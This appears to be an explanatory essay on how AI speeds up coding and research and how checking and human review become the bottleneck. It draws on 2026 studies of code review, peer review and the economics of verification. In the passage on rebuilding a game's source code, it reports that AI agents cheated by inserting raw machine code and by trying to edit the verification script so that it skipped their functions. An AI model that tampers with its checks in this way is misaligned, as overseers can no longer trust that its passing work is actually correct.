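Even if the staff were right, Amdahl's law could reconcile the two numbers. If about 52% of the work that sets the company's pace becomes 12 times as fast with AI and the rest is unchanged, the company as a whole becomes 1.9 times as fast. The remaining 48% might be training runs, decisions and the search for good ideas. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, similarly argues that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, it limits even how much more code faster coding can produce. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*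 (2026), OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its counts of code and experiments.

Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One of its new models, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) then reported an interview, published on 29 November, with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

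Both statements could be true. AI might account for much of the current progress while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. The company may also have seen a change in the month between the two, or Kavukcuoglu may have been less precise than the October report. The report should count for more, at least for the period it covers, because it is based on a measurement rather than an impression, as the interview is.

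Even a modest speed-up can be equivalent to a lot of extra labour. Under Ord's formula for teams, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7, a company would need 2.7 to four times as many people to double its pace by hiring. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI may be doing as much for the company as a much larger staff would. But the result compares people using AI with the same company at an earlier time, so it doesn't measure what the AI could do alone.

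### The missing comparison

METR's time horizons and *TasteVal* compare AI with individuals. So does a poll at OpenAI in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026). The Bun and Stripe projects compare AI with a team, but only using an estimate of how long the team would have taken.

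Another OpenAI survey comes closer to measuring AI's value to a team. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power, according to the iXBT article. A team of ten would be about as happy with six people and the agents as with ten people and no such agents. In October, the agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every day, so one might have expected a much larger effect.

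A direct test would give a human team and an AI the same specification and deadline, with a budget for each. Judges who didn't know which product came from which would assess the results, then return a year later to see how easily someone could fix or extend them. Ngo's scale compares AI with n human experts working for time t. METR has measured how t grows while n stays at one, and this test would start to measure n.

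Cost is one reason nobody has done it. Twenty engineers for a year would cost several million dollars, and a company that already has a working program has little reason to pay for it twice. A cheaper version could use projects that human teams have finished, with records of their hours and mistakes. The AI would have to work without access to the finished product, which might already be in its training data.

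The human team should probably use AI too, since few software teams now work without it. If five engineers with agents beat the agents alone, that would show people still contribute something that more copies of the agents can't replace. If they didn't, the next question would be whether the engineers could tell when the agents were wrong.

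## Why checking can cost less than producing, and when it does not

Whether engineers can tell that an AI is wrong depends largely on how much work checking takes. For some problems, such as factoring, it takes almost none. Factoring a number means finding the smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it, and the RSA encryption system relies on this being extremely hard for large numbers. In 2020 a team from France and the United States factored RSA-250, a challenge number with 250 digits. According to UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge*, this took 2,700 years of computing time, spread over many processors.

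The record fell on 3 September 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that the engineer Eric Lu posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". Any laptop can do that division in well under a second. Cook's *New RSA number factored* prints the 260-digit number and both factors, so a reader can do part of the check by hand. The factors end in 581 and 379, whose product is 220,199, and RSA-260 also ends in 199. This check would catch most mistakes, but not fake factors with endings chosen to fit.

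Nobody had to trust Lu or know the method to check the factors. Scientific American asks whether Lu really used only pencil and paper, but the factors are right either way. Checking also gets only slightly harder as the numbers grow. Cook estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key with known methods would take about ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260. That key size is the minimum now recommended. Confirming the result would still take one multiplication.

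### What P versus NP leaves open

The P versus NP question asks whether every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which a computer can at least confirm a "yes" that quickly if given the right evidence, such as a factor. Most computer scientists expect that the two classes differ, which would mean that some answers are harder to find than to check.

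A proof either way would settle little about real work. NP contains only problems with an exact test, and nobody has an exact test for a good marketing plan. The quick check also covers only "yes" answers. If an AI claims to have found a delivery route of under 500 kilometres through forty towns, a clerk can add up the distances, but there may be no quick way to confirm a claim that no shorter route exists. The reviewer in the commercial dispute would have had the same difficulty confirming that the file contained no contradictions. P and NP also describe how effort grows with problem size, whereas a manager wants to know whether checking a particular program will take an hour or a month.

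### Four kinds of test

The test of an AI's work may be a program, an experiment, an expert's judgement or the passage of years.

Checking usually takes the least work when a program does it. In 2026 the developer Maurice Heumann had AI agents rebuild the source code of the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2. Players receive only machine code, the instructions a processor carries out, not the source code the programmers wrote. Hobbyists have long tried to write source code that converts into exactly the same machine code, which took years for many games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*.

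Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* reports that Heumann's first month went badly. The agents' code was very readable but wrong. It left out some of the game's logic and added logic the game never had. A reviewing agent approved the code, partly because it had no objective standard to apply. Trying to salvage those four weeks of work took longer than starting again would have.

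The project then switched to the compiler that had produced the original game, and a script compared the rebuilt program with the original byte by byte, one function (a small unit of the program) at a time. Memory addresses can differ without being wrong, so the script checked what they referred to instead. A function that passes behaves exactly like the original, bugs included. An agent could now compile its code, compare it with the original and try again until it matched. Tom's Hardware's *Why native PC ports of console games are suddenly everywhere* credits this loop with keeping invented code out of such projects.

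Once they had the check, cheap models that had produced terrible code became useful. After almost two more months, the agents had rebuilt 99% of the functions, and 83% matched the original. Heumann believes, without a test result to confirm it, that the other 16% also behave correctly. Heumann estimates that the project used 600–700 billion tokens, which would have cost $200,000–250,000 at per-token prices. With flat-rate subscriptions, it cost about €1,200.

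The agents also tried to cheat. Some inserted machine instructions directly into the source code, and some tried to edit the script so that it skipped their functions. Heumann banned such shortcuts and added an automatic test that the script was unchanged. Even a quick check needs some protection, but protecting one script is far less work than reading the code of a whole game.

The comparison can't show whether the code is readable. Chris Lewis, who rebuilds Nintendo 64 games, wants code that a developer of the time might plausibly have written (Willison, 2025, *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*). Code can match perfectly and still fail that standard. The website decomp.dev used to rank projects by how much of a game they had matched. After people began using AI to raise the percentages with little regard for quality, the site's creator called the result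 "a hollow numbers game" and closed the public ranking.

Checking a new drug requires an experiment. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the protein to choosing a drug candidate. The industry usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

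Testing the drug on people takes longer. After a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, a second trial measured how much air 71 patients could breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that at 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose had gained 98.4 millilitres, while those on a placebo had lost 20.3. The trial was small and short, so some of the difference could be luck, and the benefit could fade. Insilico Medicine (2026) therefore began a Phase 3 trial in September with 320 patients at 47 centres in China. It will measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

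If the AI had found the molecule in an afternoon, it would have saved 18 months but left those three to four years unchanged, another case of Amdahl's law. As with factoring, though, the trial's result will not depend on anyone understanding how the AI made its choice, which is useful because nobody had previously linked this protein to fibrosis. The trial will mainly test what it was designed to test, and would probably not reveal a side effect that strikes one patient in a thousand.

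For most scientific papers, nobody has a program that can check the results or the time to repeat the experiments, so journals rely on expert judgement. A good reviewer can often see within hours that a method doesn't fit the question or that a conclusion doesn't follow. This is much faster than waiting to find out whether the paper is right, but reviewers disagree and are hard to find. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures from one large submission system, where reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

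Some work can only be checked by waiting. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, contrast a compiler error, which appears within milliseconds, with a venture-capital investment, which takes years to prove right or wrong. An AI could write the case for investing in a start-up in a minute. If the company fails eight years later, the investor still won't know whether the advice was bad or just unlucky, and the model that gave it will be long out of use.

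### When work is safe to automate

Catalini and colleagues, who are economists, build these delays into a model of which work is safe to automate. They line up all tasks from the easiest for an AI, i = 0, to the hardest, i = 1. In the simpler version of the model, each task has two costs:

c<sub>A</sub>(i) = i / K<sub>C</sub>

c<sub>H</sub>(i) = w × t<sub>fb</sub>(i) / S<sub>nm</sub>

| Symbol | Meaning |
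|---|---|
| c<sub>A</sub> | cost of having an AI do the task |
| c<sub>H</sub> | cost of having a person check the result |
| K<sub>C</sub> | computing power, combined with the knowledge that AI can draw on |
| w | cost of a qualified person's time |
| t<sub>fb</sub> | time until the truth about the result emerges |
| S<sub>nm</sub> | the checker's stock of experience |
| B | the most that anyone would pay to have the task checked |

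AI is cheaper than a person if c<sub>A</sub> is below w, and people can afford to check its work if c<sub>H</sub> is below B. A task is safe to automate only if both are true. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that meet both conditions the safe industrial zone, and rebuilding game functions clearly belongs there. Investment advice is probably in what they call the runaway risk zone, where AI is cheap but checking is unaffordable. Repairing a leaking pipe is the reverse, since a robot plumber would be expensive but anyone can see whether the leak has stopped. For some work, such as settling a family feud, both costs are too high.

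More computing power lowers the first cost but not the second. Suppose that w is 1, K<sub>C</sub> is 0.4 and people can afford to check half of all tasks, regardless of how easy they are for AI. AI is then cheaper for 40% of tasks, half of them safe and half not. If more computing power doubles K<sub>C</sub>, AI is cheaper for 80% of tasks, and the safe and unsafe shares each double from 20% to 40% of all tasks. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to deploy AI for both kinds of task, because a company that skips the checks keeps the savings while other people bear much of the cost of the errors.

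They also track a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In this example it rises from −10 to +30 percentage points. Even when the gap was −10, a fifth of all tasks were already cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

Experience lowers the cost of checking, but experienced people are expensive. A checker who is twice as effective and costs three times as much raises c<sub>H</sub> by half. People also gain much of their experience by doing the work that AI takes over. In the model, the stock of experience eventually settles at:

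S<sub>nm</sub> = (T<sub>m</sub> + T<sub>sim</sub>) / d

Here T<sub>m</sub> is the time people spend on work that AI could learn to do, T<sub>sim</sub> is the time they spend practising, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If nobody practises and AI halves T<sub>m</sub>, experience eventually halves and checking costs twice as much.

The formula for c<sub>H</sub> is crude. It includes the expert's wage for the entire wait, on the grounds that someone remains answerable for the result until the truth is known. That makes some sense for an investor but less for a drug trial, whose main costs are patients, clinics and measurements. Experience also can't shorten a 52-week trial, although it may help a company choose which drugs to test. And the model treats unchecked work as contributing nothing to production, which seems too harsh, since plenty of unchecked translations are good, even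 though nobody knows which ones.

### How cheaper papers can weaken peer review

The bottleneck that Catalini and colleagues describe arises because people's time doesn't grow with AI's output. In Achim's model of peer review, easier production can reduce the amount of checked knowledge even if the number of researchers stays the same.

Researchers in this model know how good their own work is, but the journal's editor sees only the scope of each paper, meaning how ambitious and elaborate it is, and decides how deeply reviewers should examine it. Scope is a useful signal of quality as long as a broad, elaborate paper takes too much work for weaker researchers to imitate. AI makes imitation easier. Achim cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues that suggests such signals are already failing. Among papers written with AI assistance, more sophisticated writing went with a lower chance of publication,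 the opposite of the pattern in papers written without it.

Suppose a journal receives 400 papers, 100 of them good, and has enough reviewers to examine 100. If ambitious papers are usually good, the editor might find 80 good ones by sending the most ambitious to review. If all 400 look equally ambitious, the editor has to choose at random and finds about 25. Reviewers then spend three-quarters of their time on weak papers and may offer less of it. If they offer a fifth less, they can examine only 80 papers and find about 20 good ones.

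Achim's editor has more options than the one in this example and can demand still more scope from anyone who wants a paper treated as strong. But reviewers must examine the extra material. In the version of the model Achim works out in detail, a paper with twice the scope needs twice the planned reviewer time for the same depth of review. Deeper review also has diminishing returns. If a certain amount of time confirms 63% of sound papers, doubling it confirms 86% and tripling it confirms 95%.

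In the model, even the best possible editor gives strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more. Researchers want scrutiny because it establishes the value of their work, so reserving it for strong papers would give weak researchers more reason to imitate strong ones. Beyond a certain level of technology, both the time reviewers offer and the knowledge they confirm stop growing or decline. If the editor could observe quality directly, the same technology would leave both at least as high as before. The damage therefore occurs because the editor loses a signal of quality, not because there are more papers, although submissions are rising too. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) found in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* that submissions to the preprint server arXiv were 26.8% higher in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier.

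Much depends on Achim's assumption that AI makes papers easier to produce but not to review. If AI also helps reviewers, or gives editors a more accurate first impression of a paper's quality, the model predicts more confirmed knowledge and more reviewer time. Submission fees that rise with a paper's scope could also deter imitators. Society may gain overall even if journals confirm less, because the research takes less effort to produce.

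### What checking does to the gain from AI

Suppose a task takes an expert ten days to do and one day to check. If an AI does it instantly and for nothing, the expert only has to check, and can get through at most ten times as many tasks. If checking takes three days, the gain falls to 3.3. If checking takes one day but the expert rejects half of the results, each accepted result costs two days on average and the gain is 5. In general:

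gain = a × D / C

D is the number of days the task takes by hand, C is the number of days a check takes, and a is the share of results that pass.

| Days per check | Share accepted | Expert days per accepted result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 100% | 3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 1 |

The AI saves time only if a is greater than C/D. With a one-day check, more than 10% of its results have to pass, and with a three-day check, more than 30%. This explains why Heumann could use cheap models once the script existed. When a computer can check a result in a moment, a model can be worth running even if it fails 99 times out of 100.

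The formula assumes that rejecting a result takes as long as accepting one, but an expert can often spot a bad result early. If each rejection takes a quarter of a day and half of the results are rejected, the gain is 8 instead of 5. The formula also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. If the AI keeps making the same mistake, the expert may check two attempts, give up and do the task by hand, for a total of 12 days instead of 10.

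The comparison slightly understates the possible gain from AI, because an expert's own work may need checking too. If a colleague would have spent a day checking it anyway, the task already took 11 days of expert time, and the best possible gain is 11. But people seem to trust AI's work less than their own. In a survey cited by Achim, 46% of the scientists who saved time by using AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

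### Spot checks

Checking a random sample is much cheaper than checking everything. If 1% of the items in a large batch are faulty, the chance that 300 randomly chosen items include at least one faulty one is:

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95%

The size of the batch hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for ten million items as for a hundred thousand. The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every fault. A checker who misses half of them has a 78% chance of finding at least one in 300 checks, and needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

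A sample is good for estimating how common faults are but bad for finding a particular one. In the commercial dispute, the AI cited 1,400 passages. Checking 300 of them would take 10 hours, compared with 47 hours for all of them. If the AI had misrepresented 14 passages, the sample would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. But if the whole conclusion depended on a single misread passage, the reviewer would have only a 21% chance of checking it. In a work with 10,000 parts, 300 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding a single decisive flaw.

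Spot checks therefore suit work in which each fault does a little harm, such as labelling product photos, but not a long argument or a program that controls a dam, where one fault can ruin the whole result. A reviewer can improve the odds of catching a serious fault by first identifying the parts the result depends on most and then checking all of them. That requires understanding how the parts fit together, which may take longer than the checks.

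### Why an unclear request defeats any check

Checking a result means comparing it with what someone asked for. If a shop asks an AI to make its checkout page faster, the AI might remove a slow fraud check. A timer would show that the page was faster, but the result is correct only if the shop was willing to lose the fraud check, which the shop didn't specify. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, and adding more reviewers would not resolve the disagreement.

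In Heumann's first month, the agents and their reviewer also had no agreed standard for a correct reconstruction until the byte-by-byte comparison was introduced. Making a request precise can also change it. The comparison suited Heumann, who wanted a game that behaved like the original, but it did not check whether the code was natural and readable, which other hobbyists cared about.

People often can't write down what they want but recognise it when they see it, so they can judge one agent's work themselves. Catalini and colleagues point out that the same person can't keep up with a hundred agents, and that without a written standard nobody else can easily take over the checking.

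Asking the person questions before starting, or showing them a small trial version, usually helps but also takes time. If the expert in the ten-day example needs two days to work out exactly what the client wants and one day to check the result, the gain is a factor of 3.3 instead of 10.

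## Human review of AI-written code and research papers

AI now helps people produce code and research papers faster than their colleagues can review them. At one software company, output per developer doubled within ten months, and the number of code changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which suggests that changes were no more likely to have obvious faults, but many faults take months to appear.

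### What a code reviewer does

A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, which bundles the changed lines with a short explanation. A colleague reads it, comments on particular lines, asks for revisions and approves or rejects it. The developer can merge an approved change into the main program. Newman, Bird and colleagues list several purposes of code review in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Reviewers look for defects, suggest improvements, learn how the program is changing and come to share responsibility for it.

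Tests do only part of a reviewer's job. Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. An AI fixes this by ignoring any second order for the same amount within a minute, and every test passes. A reviewer might realise that a customer who buys two identical gift cards would now receive only one. The reviewer might also know that the payment system gives each order a unique number, which would identify true duplicates, so the new rule doesn't fit the design. If the rule is in the code for the web page, whoever builds the phone app next year is unlikely to know about it. The shop could write a test for the gift cards, but only after somebody has thought of that case.

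An engineer told Newman and colleagues that AI had fixed one problem in an email program but introduced another in the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team realised this only after accepting the change.

Reviewers also used to save time when they knew the author. Another engineer used to read a dependable colleague's code less rigorously, but now checks every change as closely as an intern's. The colleague may be as good as ever, but the reviewer can't tell how much of the code the colleague has thought about.

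### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

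To estimate how much of this was due to AI, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using it, and compared that with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. The researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending.

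Review changed as much as output did:

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

The first two rows are relative to early 2025. The three rows together imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but a smaller share of the total. The unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32% while the total more than tripled, which is why the number of unreviewed pull requests rose ninefold.

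Much of the extra human review consisted of approvals without comment. The number of pull requests the median reviewer approved this way roughly doubled, while the number they commented on stayed at about three a month. Some of these approvals must have followed a careful reading that found nothing worth mentioning, but in the records they are identical to approvals by someone who barely looked.

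Quality did not fall on the available measures. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. However, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were finally fixing old bugs or fixing new ones.

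AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author, though they did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Either way, the delay per change is modest, and the company kept up mainly by letting more changes skip human review.

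### Larger changes and tired reviewers

At Meta, the average change submitted by a person contained 106% more significant lines of code than a year earlier, and each developer submitted 51% more changes. Together, these increases amount to about 3.1 times as many lines per developer. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) attribute more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. If reviewers spent the same hours as before, each line would get about a third as much review time. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

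The size of a code change itself makes review harder, because reviewers have to work out how its parts affect one another. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites research showing that large changes tend to get less useful feedback.

Newman and colleagues studied reviewers' experiences by interviewing 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, and then surveying 2,590 others in July and August 2026. The table shows how often survey respondents had various experiences, and whether these had become more or less common since AI began writing code.

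| Experience | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

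The last row is an improvement, presumably because AI writes descriptions that busy developers used to skip. Overall, though, 56% found it harder than before to keep up with the volume of reviews, 22% found it easier, and 56% felt more mentally drained by reviewing. In another survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of about 200 developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with code from AI agents, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

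These answers are good evidence that reviewers are under strain, but weaker evidence about the code. Only 9% of the people Newman and colleagues emailed responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The interviewees, who were some of the busiest reviewers, were gloomier than the survey respondents. They thought authors were repeating mistakes more often, whereas survey respondents on balance thought the opposite. Reviewers can also report only the errors they notice, so a reviewer who reads less carefully may think the code has improved.

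Using AI to help with reviews has not clearly reduced the strain on reviewers. Of those surveyed, 82% had used AI this way, and most of them thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet AI users had slightly more trouble keeping up than people who had never used it. This is probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help, so the comparison doesn't prove that AI is useless.

### From code written to software released

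A company that writes far more code doesn't necessarily release far more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. With all the tools combined, including agents that work on their own, the increases were:

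| Measure | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by a shortage of human effort at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate how easily more code can make up for less human effort, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, at 0.25. That is very low. In the simplest version of such a model, where code C and human effort H both start at 1 and matter equally, the output of one stage is:

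output = (½C<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If code becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%. Once code is that abundant, doubling human effort doubles output. The equal weights are my simplification, but with any weights there is a limit to how much more code alone can raise output.

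Fixed release schedules may explain part of the gap. A project that publishes a new version every month will still publish 12 a year if its developers become more productive, but each version will contain more. The figures imply about 13 times as many lines per release, though some of those lines are surely padding. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not. Either most of the additional apps are not very good or users haven't found them yet.

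The limit also depends on which tasks still need people. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. But if AI takes over some of the reviewing, a rise in releases would no longer be evidence that people were keeping up.

### Why fewer checks need not produce more visible faults

The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI-written code has more faults, as one would expect if people check each line less carefully. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, describes an early version of a study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. The study covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies whose data Jellyfish holds, and found faster coding with no apparent loss of quality. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, Google's research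 programme on software delivery, in which teams that used more AI delivered more software, but less stably.

Quality can also seem better or worse depending on whether one counts bugs in total or per change. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and had 9% more bugs. That is about 45% fewer bugs per pull request, but the total is what affects customers.

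Less review might do little visible harm, partly because review may never have caught many faults. He and colleagues cite a 2015 paper titled "Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs". AI reviewers and automatic tests may also catch the simple mistakes that people used to find, leaving human reviewers free to think about design. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards such higher-level concerns. AI may write code with fewer obvious mistakes, too.

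The other possibility is that the harm is there but hasn't surfaced. Suppose a subtle fault takes a year on average to come to light, with the same chance of discovery every day. The share that developers discover within two weeks is:

1 − e<sup>−14/365</sup> ≈ 4%

If careless review doubled such faults from 20 to 40 per thousand changes, developers would find fewer than one extra fault per thousand changes in those two weeks. A study that tracked changes for only two weeks would almost certainly miss the increase.

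Counting how often developers undo changes also misses many faults that are found late. Undoing a change is easy the day after the merge, when nothing else depends on it. Six months later, other code relies on it, so developers usually write a repair instead. That repair counts as another merged pull request and helps the company reach its target.

Some damage never shows up as a fault that anyone would undo. New code may duplicate something the program already does, so that a later developer updates one copy and forgets the other. A team may also gradually lose track of how its own program works. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that code review was the main way to understand what was happening in the product, and so was reluctant to hand it to an agent. The researchers therefore treat their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower deterioration.

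Patent offices offer a better test of what happens when reviewers have less time, because the quality of their decisions can be judged years later. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. The bad patents caused no problems on the day they were granted, and the same may be true of a badly designed code change on the day a developer merges it. Software companies could run a similar test by tracking carefully reviewed and hastily reviewed changes for several years, but AI hasn't been writing most of their code for long enough.

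### More papers for the same reviewers

Journals have the same problem, and they also can't control how many people submit papers. According to publishers' figures collected by Achim, submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. By comparison, the number of scientific publications grew by roughly 4–6% a year for much of the twentieth century. AI is probably responsible for much of the acceleration, since researchers who adopted language models then produced 24–89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and background.

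Reviewers are harder to recruit, but they don't seem to be doing less work. In the submission system where the share of accepted invitations roughly halved between 2018 and 2024, the number of invitations more than doubled, so reviewers agreed to write at least as many reviews in 2024 as in 2018. Recruitment also began getting harder long before AI could write papers. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

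AI has made it harder to decide which papers deserve a reviewer's time. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers used clear prose as a sign of clear thought and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. That worked reasonably well while good writing took effort, but now anyone can produce it with AI. Kostakos proposes that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. This would be fairer to researchers who write badly, but it would also remove an imperfect shortcut when reviewers have more papers to read. In Achim's model of peer review, losing such shortcuts does more damage than the number of papers.

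Some reviewers have responded by letting AI do the work. Naito cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that when the AAAI conference openly added AI-written reviews in a trial, 54% of respondents found them useful, but 49% thought they missed points that a person would probably have caught. Unlike an openly labelled AI review, one that a reviewer submits secretly leaves the editor believing that an expert has read the paper.

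Reviewers seem to skip even easy checks. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, and USENIX Security contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. A reviewer can usually expose an invented reference by searching for its title. But a false reference often has no effect on a paper's main result, and a reviewer with three hours may well do better to examine the experiment. False references also suggest that the authors did not read their own papers carefully.

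Authors do spend time checking what AI gives them. In the survey that Achim cites, nearly half of the scientists spend more than a quarter of the time they save with AI on checking its output. If one of them saves eight hours a week, fewer than six remain after checking. That is still worthwhile for the scientist, assuming the estimates are right, but people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without AI.

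The survey also leaves out the time other people spend checking the work. Suppose AI saves an author 40 hours on a paper, and the author spends 10 of them checking it and the other 30 writing a second paper. If three reviewers spend five hours each on the second paper, their 15 hours offset half of the author's gain. The author has little reason to consider that time, because reviewers are usually unpaid.

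### Ways to ration review

#### Smaller changes

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, only 18% of respondents had used or seen rules that block large or complicated pull requests, but about 60% of those respondents ranked such rules among the two most helpful measures they knew. That share was nearly as high as the share for the most popular measure.

Limits on pull request size help when an author has combined unrelated changes. They help less when a change is large because the task is large. Splitting 1,000 lines into ten pull requests leaves just as many lines to review, and ten different reviewers might each approve a piece without noticing that the pieces don't work together. If a company measures output by counting pull requests, splitting the change would also make the same work count as ten times as much.

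#### Review by risk

Meta has gone furthest in sorting code changes by risk. Its system, RADAR, lets some changes into the main program without human review. A change must first come from an eligible author or an approved automatic tool and avoid sensitive areas, such as code subject to financial regulation. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a serious incident. A language model reads the code and must rate every part as safe with high confidence. If any check fails, the change goes to a person.

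The statistical model can, for example, flag 10% of changes that include 60% of those that will cause incidents. Suppose that ten out of 10,000 changes would cause one. People who review only the riskiest 1,000 changes will see six of the ten, and no one will review the other four. A change in the riskiest group is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one in the rest. An hour of review is therefore much more useful there, although the reviewers still have to recognise the faults.

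By the time of the study, RADAR had examined 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Adams and colleagues report that developers undid these changes a third as often as others, and that these changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so the rates would probably have been low under any kind of review, and they don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. The results suggest that Meta can stop having people review many routine changes without much immediate harm.

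Sorting by risk works less well for damage that builds up slowly. Training a model to predict incidents does not teach it to flag a small change that causes no incident but makes the program slightly harder to understand, even if it is the thousandth such change that year. Adams and colleagues also note that review spreads knowledge through a company. They think Meta is losing little of this benefit so far, because the changes that skip review are unusual, but that it could lose more as RADAR takes on more changes.

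#### Limits on submissions

In 2025, the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review. In 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Naito argues that such limits, if strict enough, can stop the growth in submissions, which hiring reviewers can't do. If the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years of growth.

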